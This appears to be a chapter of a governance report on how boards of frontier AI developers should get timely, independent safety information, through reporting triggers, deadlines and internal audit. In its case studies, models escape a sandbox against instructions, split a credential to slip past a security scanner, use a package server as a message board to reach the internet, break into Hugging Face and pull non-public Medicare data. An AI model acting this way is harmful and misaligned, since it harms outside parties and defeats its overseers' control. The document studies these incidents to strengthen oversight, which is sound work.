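Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives any director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to being a director, and a court can order the company to comply. Delaware judges read this right broadly, though a company can usually withhold its lawyers' advice from a director with whom it is openly in dispute. Shareholders can also demand company records under Section 220, which is how the plaintiff in the Blue Bell case obtained the board's minutes.

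Directors' right to inspect company records is most useful for checking a report they already have. Helen Toner did not need a court to check what Altman had told the board about approvals for the GPT-4 enhancements, but she knew to check because he had mentioned them. Directors cannot ask for a test result they have never heard of, and the right does not oblige anyone to create records. Suing the company they oversee is also awkward for part-time directors, and the model may already be in use by the time a judge rules. To learn about things they don't know to ask for, directors need a rule that requires other people to tell them.

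### Two standards above the legal minimum

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026 about what nonprofit boards customarily expect. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his total so far at $300,000 to $375,000, according to The Mendocino Voice. They asked him to assume facts they hoped to prove, including that Altman had skipped GPT-4 Turbo's safety review and misled others about it. On that assumption, Schizer said, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model proved safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

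Schizer had never been an expert witness before, and OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer reasonably answered that he did not need to know the technology to describe a board's responsibilities, and he had also run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. Regardless of who paid for his opinion, he is right that skipping a review matters even when nothing goes wrong. A board that hears about skipped reviews only when they lead to bad results cannot judge whether the review process works. But an instruction to give the board "complete" information is not usable, because no board could read it all.

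The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have voluntarily signed, is more specific. Its Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, the code's term for severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a developer must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how it identifies, prioritises, mitigates, monitors and controls these risks. The developer can choose who does the assessing, but it must report the results to its management body or an equivalent, such as the board, which is responsible for overseeing systemic risk.

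A commitment like this would have helped Blue Bell's directors, because it would have required someone to report to them on whether food safety controls worked. But it deals more with whether a company's processes are adequate than with particular events. A board could receive a sound assessment of those processes in March and not be told about a model that escaped its restrictions in April.

### Report what could change a board decision

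A board can turn these general duties into a list of what must be reported by asking which decisions it has to make. Executives should report anything that could change one of those decisions.

So the board first has to list the decisions it makes itself. Allen's usual legal minimum includes mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and appointing and paying the chief executive. A frontier developer's board can reserve more for itself, such as releasing a model above a certain capability level or amending the safety framework (the company's published policy on detecting and managing severe risks from its models). If it reserves little, the rule will produce a short list of what must be reported. But every board decides whether to keep the chief executive, so evidence that executives have misinformed directors must always be reported.

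The rule should apply to kinds of facts the board names in advance, not to each fact as it turns up. Suppose directors would delay a release if they thought the chance of a serious failure was above 1 percent, and a planned test could put it at 0.1 percent or 3 percent. The test could change their decision, so the result belongs in the board papers either way. If executives send only the results they consider worrying, directors who hear nothing can't tell whether the test went well, nobody ran it, or someone decided 3 percent was acceptable.

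Reporting triggers also need to be events that an outsider could recognise. A requirement to report "important launches" leaves executives to judge importance, and OpenAI's staff misjudged ChatGPT in good faith. By contrast, anyone can tell whether a product is available to the public. A fixed list lets the board hold a chief executive responsible for leaving something out, which the board in Adams and Ferreira's model cannot do.

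| Item | What triggers a report | Board decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Public releases | People outside the company are about to get a new way to use a model, including through demos and partners' tests | Whether to approve, delay or attach conditions to the release |
| Internal deployment | Staff are about to start using a new model, or an existing model is about to gain new permissions, such as changing training code unsupervised | Whether safeguards inside the company are good enough to go ahead |
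| Capability thresholds | Someone finds preliminary evidence that a model may have reached a threshold in the safety framework | Whether to continue training, and which safeguards to require |
| Incidents | A model gets past a safeguard or affects someone outside the company; executives pause a model or lift a pause | Whether to stop or resume use, and whether to order an outside inquiry |
| Weakened safeguards | Someone skips a required review, removes a control or loosens its settings | Whether to accept the extra risk or reverse the change |
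| Changes to the safety framework | Executives propose new wording, definitions or deadlines | Whether to approve the change |
| Staff dissent | An executive overrules a written objection from someone responsible for a safety review | Whether to approve the disputed step, and how far to rely on the executives' account |

Besides the seven items on this list, executives should give the board the ordinary annual declaration of outside interests. It would have revealed Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which none of the seven items would have done.

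The threshold item covers preliminary evidence because confirmation can take weeks, and training may continue in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written before the company released its model Astra, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It also said that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A board that hears only about confirmed crossings may hear too late to use some of its options.

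The item on weakened safeguards will cause the most arguments, since engineers adjust controls constantly and usually for good reasons. For example, they may loosen a monitor because staff will look for ways around one that interrupts them too often. The board should hear when a change makes the monitor catch fewer bad actions in testing, but it doesn't need to hear about every adjustment. Without those test results, directors have to take the engineers' word that a change hasn't weakened the safeguard.

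Staff dissent needs a narrow trigger because researchers disagree all the time, and a board that received every objection would soon stop reading them. An overruled objection from the person whose job was to review the model is rarer and much more informative. It also gives directors an account of the facts that the chief executive did not choose, although executives could still tone it down unless the board receives the objector's own words.

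### Two cases that test the list

ChatGPT would probably not have set off the threshold trigger, since it ran on an existing model. The release trigger would have applied because ChatGPT gave the public a new way to use that model, but a rule about "new models" or "major products" would have missed the launch. If the release trigger includes partners' tests, it also covers Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

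A broad trigger for reporting releases will also cover many launches that turn out not to matter. For most of these, a two-sentence note to the board is enough, saying what the company is releasing, to whom, and whether the safety review is complete. Directors who received such a note about ChatGPT might well have ignored it, but they could have asked about it before the launch instead of after.

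OpenAI disclosed a contrasting case on 20 July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access and saw behaviour that its existing tests had not caught.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results. OpenAI quickly took the submission down,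 but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own record entries.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never read the whole credential. Its reasoning and its messages to the user showed that it did this to get around the scanner. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

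A release trigger would have missed all of this, because OpenAI had not released the model. The threshold trigger might have missed it too, since existing tests had not captured the behaviour. The internal deployment trigger would have required OpenAI to tell directors about the model before staff began using it, and the incident trigger would have required it to report the sandbox escape and then the pause. OpenAI did not give the date of the pause or mention the board in its account, so it is unclear how much its directors knew.

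The incident item also covers the decision to lift a pause, which a busy board might otherwise treat as the end of the matter. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI may have been right to call this minor, but a director might have asked who set the severity scale and whether a failed attempt should count for less than a successful one.

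Internal deployment will matter more if AI speeds up AI research. A developer would then have reason to use its best models to build their successors long before selling access to them, and perhaps to keep some entirely for itself. Gomez and colleagues observe that external checks still largely exclude the internal use of models before release. A board that learns about models only when they reach the public would hear of the riskiest work late or never.

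### When the papers are too long

Executives could comply with every item on this list and still leave directors uninformed, perhaps unintentionally, by sending them three hundred pages. The oversight cases encourage this, since directors tend to win when they can point to committees, protocols and regular reports. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they can produce when shareholders demand records. That is sensible advice for a company expecting a lawsuit, but a document written to prove that directors were warned may communicate the warning poorly.

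Suppose five directors each have time to read half of a 300-page pack. People start at the front, so if all five stop around page 150, nobody reads page 250, and adding a sixth director who reads the same way doesn't help. A safety result in an appendix could therefore go unread by the whole board, even though the minutes correctly record that every director received it. If each of the five picked pages at random instead, the chance that nobody read a particular page would be one in 32.

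The selection rule helps here because it can also be used to exclude reports. If no possible version of a report would change a board decision, the report doesn't belong in the pack. Many routine updates would fail this test. Allen's opinion supports cutting them, since he wrote that directors' duty to be informed does not require knowing every detail of the company's operations.

Incidents also need sorting by severity. In one case that OpenAI lists as low-severity, the model started a coding tool with an unnecessary setting that gave it more freedom. A board does not need a separate report on each such case, but it could use a count of them alongside the previous count, because an increase might change its view of the safeguards. The board should receive a separate report on the sandbox escape.

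The remaining items can go on a front sheet of one or two pages, in order of how much they could change. Each entry should name the decision, what is new since the last report, the worst result and anyone responsible for safety who disagrees. The full test reports should stay where directors can open them without asking permission. For the model in the contest, an entry might read: "The model found a way out of its sandbox in an hour and published results. Existing tests did not predict this. Internal use is paused, and the board needs to decide the conditions for resuming it."

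A short sheet brings back the risk of selective reporting, because its writer decides which result to present as the worst and can pick a mild one. Blue Bell's board, for example, could have received a neat front sheet that played down the sanitation audit. Fixed headings make omissions easier to notice, and directors can check a few entries against the full reports each time, but they still depend on the writer's honesty.

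## Setting how often and how fast the board is told

Directors can do little with an honest, well-ordered front sheet if it describes something that happened two months ago. Part of the delay comes from the meeting calendar. The eleven Israeli companies whose minutes Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied each held about 14 board meetings and 22 committee meetings a year, so their boards met roughly every 26 days. A board that follows the quarterly accounts meets every 91 days. A director who gives the company, say, 250 hours a year averages about five hours a week.

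A board can ask for reports at regular intervals, called a reporting cadence. It can also set event triggers, which are rules that the board must be told about specified events within a fixed time, regardless of when it next meets. How much the board needs these triggers depends on the reporting lag, the time between an event and directors hearing about it.

### How old the news is

This estimate is original arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose a board meets every *T* days, and the company takes *d* days to detect an event and write it up. If events are equally likely on any day, a finished report waits *T*/2 days on average for the next meeting, and *T* days at worst. Directors therefore hear about an event *T*/2 + *d* days after it happens on average, and *T* + *d* days after at worst.

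Models keep improving during this delay. A common measure of their capability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, both reported that it was doubling about every four months. If capability doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(delay/*D*) before the board is told.

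Suppose a board meets quarterly (*T* = 91), the company needs three weeks to detect and write up an event (*d* = 21), and capability doubles every 120 days (*D* = 120). The board's news is then 66.5 days old on average, and the models become 1.47 times as capable in that time. At worst the news is 112 days old, and the models become 1.9 times as capable. If AI then makes research run three times faster, so that *D* falls to 40, the models become 3.2 times as capable over the average delay and 7.0 times as capable over the longest.

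| Capability doubles every | Growth over the average delay (66.5 days) | Growth over the longest delay (112 days) | Longest delay that keeps growth to 1.25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.29 | 1.54 | 58 days |
| 120 days | 1.47 | 1.91 | 39 days |
| 60 days (research twice as fast) | 2.16 | 3.65 | 19 days |
| 40 days (research three times as fast) | 3.2 | 7.0 | 13 days |

The 180-day row is a check on the choice of measure. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in training, another stand-in for capability, doubles roughly every six months. (The second column gives growth at the average delay. Growth averaged over all possible delays is slightly higher, 1.49 instead of 1.47 in the 120-day row, because long delays count for more.)

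If capability doubles every 120 days and the board wants to hear of events before it has grown by more than a quarter, the board has 39 days. The company takes 21 of those days, so the board would have to meet about every 17 days to stay within the limit every time, or every 35 days to stay within it on average. That is demanding but possible, and the Israeli boards met often enough to stay within the limit on average.

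With research running three times faster, the whole delay has to stay under 13 days, which is less than *d* alone. More meetings cannot solve this, because even a board that met every day would hear of events 21 days late, after capability had grown by a factor of 1.44. The company has to detect and describe events faster, and then send the news when it is ready, as an event trigger requires, instead of holding it for a meeting.

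The limit of 1.25 is arbitrary, but a looser one changes little. A board that tolerated growth of 1.5 times would have 23 days, leaving two days between meetings.

### What the estimate leaves out

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. Doubling it might hardly matter if the model can't reach the internet, but could matter a great deal if it has found a way to. Capability also tends to increase in steps. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an event from two months ago could still concern the newest model, while the company could have just replaced the model involved in an event from two days ago.

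The formula also treats every day of delay as equally harmful. If executives have already switched the model off, telling directors a week late does little harm, but a day is a long time if the model is still running. The formula assumes that research running three times faster cuts the doubling time to a third, which is too pessimistic if chip supply or testing time holds progress back. The numbers are good enough for comparing one calendar with another, but they don't measure danger.

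### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of how well they could find and exploit security holes, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline that starts well before July.

On 12 May, an AI agent (a model working on a task by itself) could not find a file it needed. It left a note requesting the file on an internal server called Artifactory, which was meant to supply agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access.

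On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

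AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Within 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without identifying the attacker. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led to the investigation that linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

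The break-in moved too fast for any board to intervene. Directors would have needed to hear about the earlier signs, and there were 46 days between 26 May and 11 July in which to tell them. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

It is not public when directors first heard of any of this. In its technical report, OpenAI said that response teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" but did not say when the board was told. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the review had oversight from the Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors responsible for this area. The notice that OpenAI (2026) first posted on 21 July mentions regular briefings to the committee, but OpenAI has since edited the page, so the mention does not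 show when the briefings began. The committee was therefore involved by 24 July at the latest, four days after the company made the connection.

That would be fairly quick, but it concerns the break-in, not the warnings that came before it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier sandbox failures. Whether it had matters more than the July date, because only those failures left time to act before the break-in.

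A trigger for telling the board could easily have missed these incidents. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board even in early July, so a deadline that ran from when leaders recognised a serious incident would not have started. The team that saw agents on the internet in May did not have to judge how serious this was to see that a model had got past a safeguard. The deadline should run from when any employee sees that happen.

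A notice to the board on 27 June would presumably have included the advice that the run could continue, and directors might well have accepted it. But by 5 July they would have had three notices in six weeks about agents misusing the same server. Even a director who knew nothing about package servers could have asked why the tests were starting again two days later.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found another break-in only by going back through its records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the sequence. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible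 agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Counting by Australian dates, 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the break-in, and another 29 passed before it told the agency. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day because the break-in happened on 18 June in the United States.) A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because nobody had noticed the break-in yet, but it could have removed most of the other 29.

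OpenAI's email then went unread for almost 36 hours in a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A company could make the same mistake with its own directors by uploading an urgent notice to the website where they collect their meeting papers.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". No account of the affair gives the date OpenAI told its directors. They may have heard in August, since their committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review then, but that is a guess.

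| | Agents reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | By 26 May | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI notices | Around 26 May | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells those affected | Not applicable | 20 July | 10 September |
| Directors hear | Not public | By 24 July; exact date not public | No date found |

### OpenAI's deadlines for telling the public

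OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for publishing such incidents, but it is not known to have set any for reporting them to its board. It announced the deadlines on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on models that had behaved in unintended ways. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

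Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and investigators then sort it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed timetable.

Six business days are eight to ten calendar days, and twelve are sixteen to eighteen. Either would be a large improvement on the gaps between OpenAI's discovery of the six incidents and their publication, which ran from 38 to 153 days, with a median of 114, based on the discovery dates listed by Financial Express. If research ran three times faster, a target of six business days would still fit within the 13-day limit calculated above, but a target of twelve would not.

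One of the six reports concerns the Artifactory message board, which OpenAI lists as discovered on 25 May. If the targets had existed then, OpenAI would have published the case by 2 June or 10 June, at least a month before the Hugging Face break-in, unless investigators had put it on the slow track. Directors would then have learned of it from the newspapers, if not earlier.

Serious cases go on the slow track. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting outsiders go there too, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Taking time before publishing these cases makes sense because an early announcement could point attackers to an unfixed security hole, and the affected company should hear first.

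But those reasons hardly apply to directors, who have to keep the company's secrets anyway. Unlike OpenAI's public deadlines, a board's should be shortest for the worst events. At a minimum, directors should hear about an incident before the public does. At a company that published within six days, a board told of incidents only at its quarterly meetings would often hear after the public did.

### How often to audit

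Event triggers work only if someone notices the event and passes it on. Internal audit, a unit that checks the company's controls and reports to the board, can find out whether that happens, but this also takes time. Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often auditors revise their plan from how often they examine each area. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and guidance recommends reviewing the assessment every quarter.

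The risks a board oversees can change significantly within a quarter. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks carried out with its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work, so an audit plan written in the summer would have had the wrong priorities by winter.

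They describe four options for how often to examine an area. The last column applies the 120-day doubling time to the longest wait for findings, ignoring the weeks an ordinary audit takes.

| Option | Main cost | Best suited to | Growth in capability during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Findings go out of date | Board oversight, decision rights and other arrangements that change slowly | 8.2 times over 365 days |
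| Twice a year or quarterly | Repeated interviews and document requests for the same teams | Controls on the newest models, and follow-up after a serious incident | 1.7 times over 91 days |
| Ad hoc | Only limited assurance, and disruption at short notice | An unexpected incident or a sudden change in the organisation | 1.3 to 1.4 times over six to eight weeks |
| Continuous | Expensive software, specialist staff and tight data security | Logging, access controls and other things a program can check | Close to none |

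In other industries, high-risk areas usually get an annual audit, and quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries. One reason is that a formal audit can take several weeks to prepare, carry out and write up. Gomez and colleagues also adopt the term "assurance fatigue" for what happens when auditors return too often. At an AI developer, those auditors would often interrupt the safety staff whose work the board most wants done.

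In a fast-moving field, continuous auditing probably suits some controls. A program can check every hour whether monitoring is switched on for every model that has access to tools. That check would have been useful at OpenAI, whose chief scientist admitted that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. But a program cannot check whether the directors understood their last briefing, and somebody has to check the program. The sensible choice is a mixture, with annual audits of oversight arrangements, quarterly audits of a few fast-changing controls, and enough spare capacity for a rapid review when something goes wrong.

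### How soon might research speed up?

The threefold speed-up used above is a scenario, and the evidence on how close it might be is mixed. Anthropic has an index that measures how much of its AI research and development is led by its own model, Claude, under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, though the direction is hard to doubt. It also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its research.

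These two results are compatible. If people still choose what to study and a shortage of chips still delays experiments, a model could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole process much faster. For setting deadlines, the speed of progress matters, not the share of work a model leads.

A twofold speedup is close to the point where scheduled reporting stops working. With *d* at 21 days and growth capped at 1.25 times, growth during the write-up alone exceeds the cap once research runs about 1.84 times faster than in 2026. On Anthropic's evidence, a board that met every couple of weeks could still just about manage without event triggers.

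Planning on that would be unwise. The index went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, a period in which a board that meets quarterly would meet only twice. A board that waits for proof of acceleration will get it late, because the proof will arrive on the schedule the board needs to replace. Directors can decide now what would make them tighten the schedule. For example, they could ask for a monthly estimate of research speed and agree that every deadline longer than two days halves once the estimate passes 1.5 times the 2026 pace. Executives should have to explain how they made the estimate, since a low one would spare them some work.

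### What faster reporting costs

Finding events sooner takes computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring system examines a model's internal activity for every fragment of text the model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing required. OpenAI now requires the system for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its most capable models.

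That is expensive, but it would help more than extra meetings. OpenAI said that a related system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. If monitoring reduced *d* from 21 days to one, a board facing a threefold speed-up could wait nearly 12 days between reports. With *d* still at 21 days, no reporting interval would be short enough. The alerts should go to staff who can stop a model at any hour, and directors need to know whether anyone acted on them.

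Reporting also takes time, mostly for the people who write the reports. Suppose a company sends fifty notices a year, and each takes two people half a day. That adds up to fifty working days, often for the people trying to contain the incident, since they usually understand it best. A director who spends fifteen minutes a week reading the notices uses only 13 of their 250 hours a year. Because the notices take directors so little time, the board will be tempted to ask for more than it should. It can limit the burden by accepting a first notice of three sentences, covering what happened, whether it is still happening and what nobody knows yet.

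Early reports are often wrong. Someone may report a harmless test as an escape, or the reverse. Directors who have reacted to a false alarm will take the next one less seriously, and if forty-nine notices in fifty come to nothing, they will start to skim. It helps to separate notices that require a decision from those that only inform, and to correct mistakes openly rather than delay the first notice until the facts are certain. In the Medicare case, 29 days went by while people waited for certainty.

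Frequent notices might also draw directors into running the company. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who expects the board to interfere shares less with it. A director who calls an engineer after every notice would make executives regret sending them. Fixed triggers weaken this effect because executives no longer choose whether to send a notice, but they still choose how frank to be. Directors should normally save their questions for the next meeting unless a model is still causing harm or someone is about to take a step that is hard to reverse.

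This is a reason to reserve short deadlines for a small number of events, including serious incidents, and report the rest on a slower schedule. OpenAI's committee is made up of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff, so the committee could not read everything anyway.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below sets a deadline for each kind of report listed in the previous section and for a few regular reports. The deadlines are judgments, and a board should adjust them to its own company. For unplanned events, the time allowed starts when any employee first sees a sign of the event, whether or not a manager agrees that it is serious. For planned steps, the deadline falls a set time before the step, so that directors hear about it while they can still object.

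Urgent notices should go by phone or direct message to two named directors. If neither confirms receipt within twelve hours, the sender calls the rest of the board. The next report should list any missed deadline and the reason for it, so that directors can see whether late notices form a pattern.

| What the board hears about | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A model affects someone outside the company | Call or message within 24 hours, written note within three days, then weekly updates until the case closes |
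| A model gets past a safeguard inside the company | Notice within 48 hours |
| Preliminary evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold | Notice within 48 hours |
| Executives pause a model, or plan to lift a pause | Same day for a pause; three business days before lifting one |
| An executive overrules a written safety objection | One business day, and before the disputed step goes ahead |
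| Someone skips a required review or weakens a control | Three business days |
| Staff are about to start using a new model, or a model is about to gain new permissions | Five business days before |
| Public releases, including demos and partners' tests | Five business days before |
| Changes to the safety framework | Draft text fifteen business days before the vote |
| Count of minor incidents, and estimate of research speed | Monthly |
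| Internal audit findings | Yearly for oversight arrangements, quarterly for controls on the newest models, and within eight weeks of a serious incident |
| Directors' and executives' outside interests | Yearly, and within ten business days of any change |

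## Giving directors information that does not pass through the chief executive

Reporting deadlines make executives tell the board sooner, but executives still write the notices. To check those notices, directors need information that the chief executive does not edit. They would need it even if the chief executive were honest, because chief executives also depend on what other people tell them.

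A second source of information helps a board most when it does not draw on the same summaries the chief executive receives. Suppose, for illustration, that news of serious problems passes through three managers before it reaches the chief executive, and each manager passes on 90 percent of it. Only 73 percent arrives, so even if the chief executive reports all of it, the board does not hear about 27 of every 100 problems. An auditor who works from the original records, and would find 60 percent of all problems on their own, reduces that to 11. If the auditor relies on the managers' summaries half the time, the board misses 19.

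Two accounts are also useful when they conflict. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. That doesn't mean the risk was high, but a director who had read only Anthropic's report would have had less reason to ask for better evidence.

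A board can open four channels of this kind.

| Channel | Who appoints and pays | What it can see | How it reaches directors | How executives can weaken it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board should approve the head of audit; the company pays | In principle everything, including logs and staff | Reports directly to a board committee | Squeezing its budget, access or careers | Staff time and delayed releases |
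| External evaluators | Usually the company chooses; donors or the company pay | Whatever the agreement allows | Mostly through public reports, unless the board arranges more | Choosing the evaluator, redacting reports, not renewing | Security risk and staff time |
| Meetings with safety staff | Directors choose whom to meet; no extra pay | The staff's own work | In person, with no executives present | Coaching staff or picking who attends | A few hours of directors' time |
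| Staff reports | Employees come forward themselves; the company pays for the hotline | Whatever employees happen to notice | Hotline or named director | Retaliation and unclear rules | Investigating mistaken or malicious reports |

### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes an arrangement in which the executive in charge of risk tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that executive's reports. An auditor might say, for example, that the method behind a risk estimate is flawed. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit unit.

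One job for auditors would be to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A framework may require a pause if safeguards are inadequate, and a pause would be extremely expensive, so the people assessing the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors can attend the meetings, interview those involved and read the documents. They can also ask why the company tests for some dangerous capabilities and not others, which few directors would think to ask when looking at a page of test results.

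Schuett said in 2023 that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed at OpenAI. It probably would have changed nothing about the ChatGPT launch. But an auditor who compared the safety panel's records with what Altman told directors about the three GPT-4 enhancements could have found the discrepancy that Helen Toner reportedly found, without a director having to ask.

Schuett also set out three limits, one of which is that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. A board may well want that delay, but if AI speeds up research, each week of delay will hold back more progress and executives will press harder for a quick audit.

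Senior managers can also informally capture auditors who are formally independent. The board can make this harder by controlling the hiring, pay and dismissal of the head of audit itself. Pay needs particular care at an AI company because staff often own shares, and an auditor with a large shareholding loses money when a release is delayed, just as the executives do.

Finally, audit results depend on the auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggested training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. AI tools could help a small team read more, but an auditor who searches a developer's logs with that developer's own model is partly relying on what is being audited.

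### What auditors should check

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects into three levels. The table adds an example question for each.

| Level | Example question | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the safety tests show what the model can really do? | Test results, logs and sometimes the model itself | Theft of the model |
| System | Would monitoring catch a model that left its sandbox? | Procedures, logs, incident records and interviews | How often the model will try |
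| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, knowing the right facts? | Minutes, policies and interviews | Controls that don't work in practice |

Governance audits cost the least and stay current longest, so a new audit team will be tempted to do only those. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger with Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers breached in 2017. Investigators found that Equifax had written risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which the attackers exploited. An auditor who read only the policies could have given Equifax a good report shortly before the breach.

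Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date as people find new ways around safeguards. Many developers already pay outside specialists to test their models, so internal audit would probably add most at the system level, by checking whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work day to day. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this, but they still need the model tests to judge how much danger the controls must contain.

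### Who should do the auditing

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. In-house auditors get to know the systems well and can handle secrets without sending them outside, but people outside the company may suspect them of going easy on their employer. Auditors who come from the safety team may also audit controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before reviewing their old work.

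An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, though it may also want to sell consulting to the company. It knows less about how the company works, and the company must either send it sensitive material or let it work without that material.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed approach, in which a head of audit on the company's staff sets the plan, reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The specialists add expertise, while the most sensitive material can stay with the internal team. The drawback is that people can easily lose track of who owns a finding and who has to follow it up.

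A company can outsource internal audit at first and bring it in-house later. Monzo, a British bank, went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a mostly in-house team by 2024. An AI developer with no internal auditors could do the same, starting by hiring an outside firm for governance audits, which involve the fewest technical secrets.

### What auditors need to see

Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. At a frontier developer, this could include a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore sort information by sensitivity.

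Organisation charts, policies and board minutes carry little security risk, so auditors should see all of them. Procedures and system documents are more sensitive because they could help an attacker get around a control. Interviews and incident records can be embarrassing as well as sensitive, but auditors need them to find out whether people follow the procedures. At Boeing, audits found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

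A company can usually give partial access to even its most sensitive material, such as weights, logs and infrastructure details. When the evaluator Apollo Research studied whether two OpenAI models schemed against their users, OpenAI let it read the models' private written reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. Auditors can also work in a locked-down environment that records what they do.

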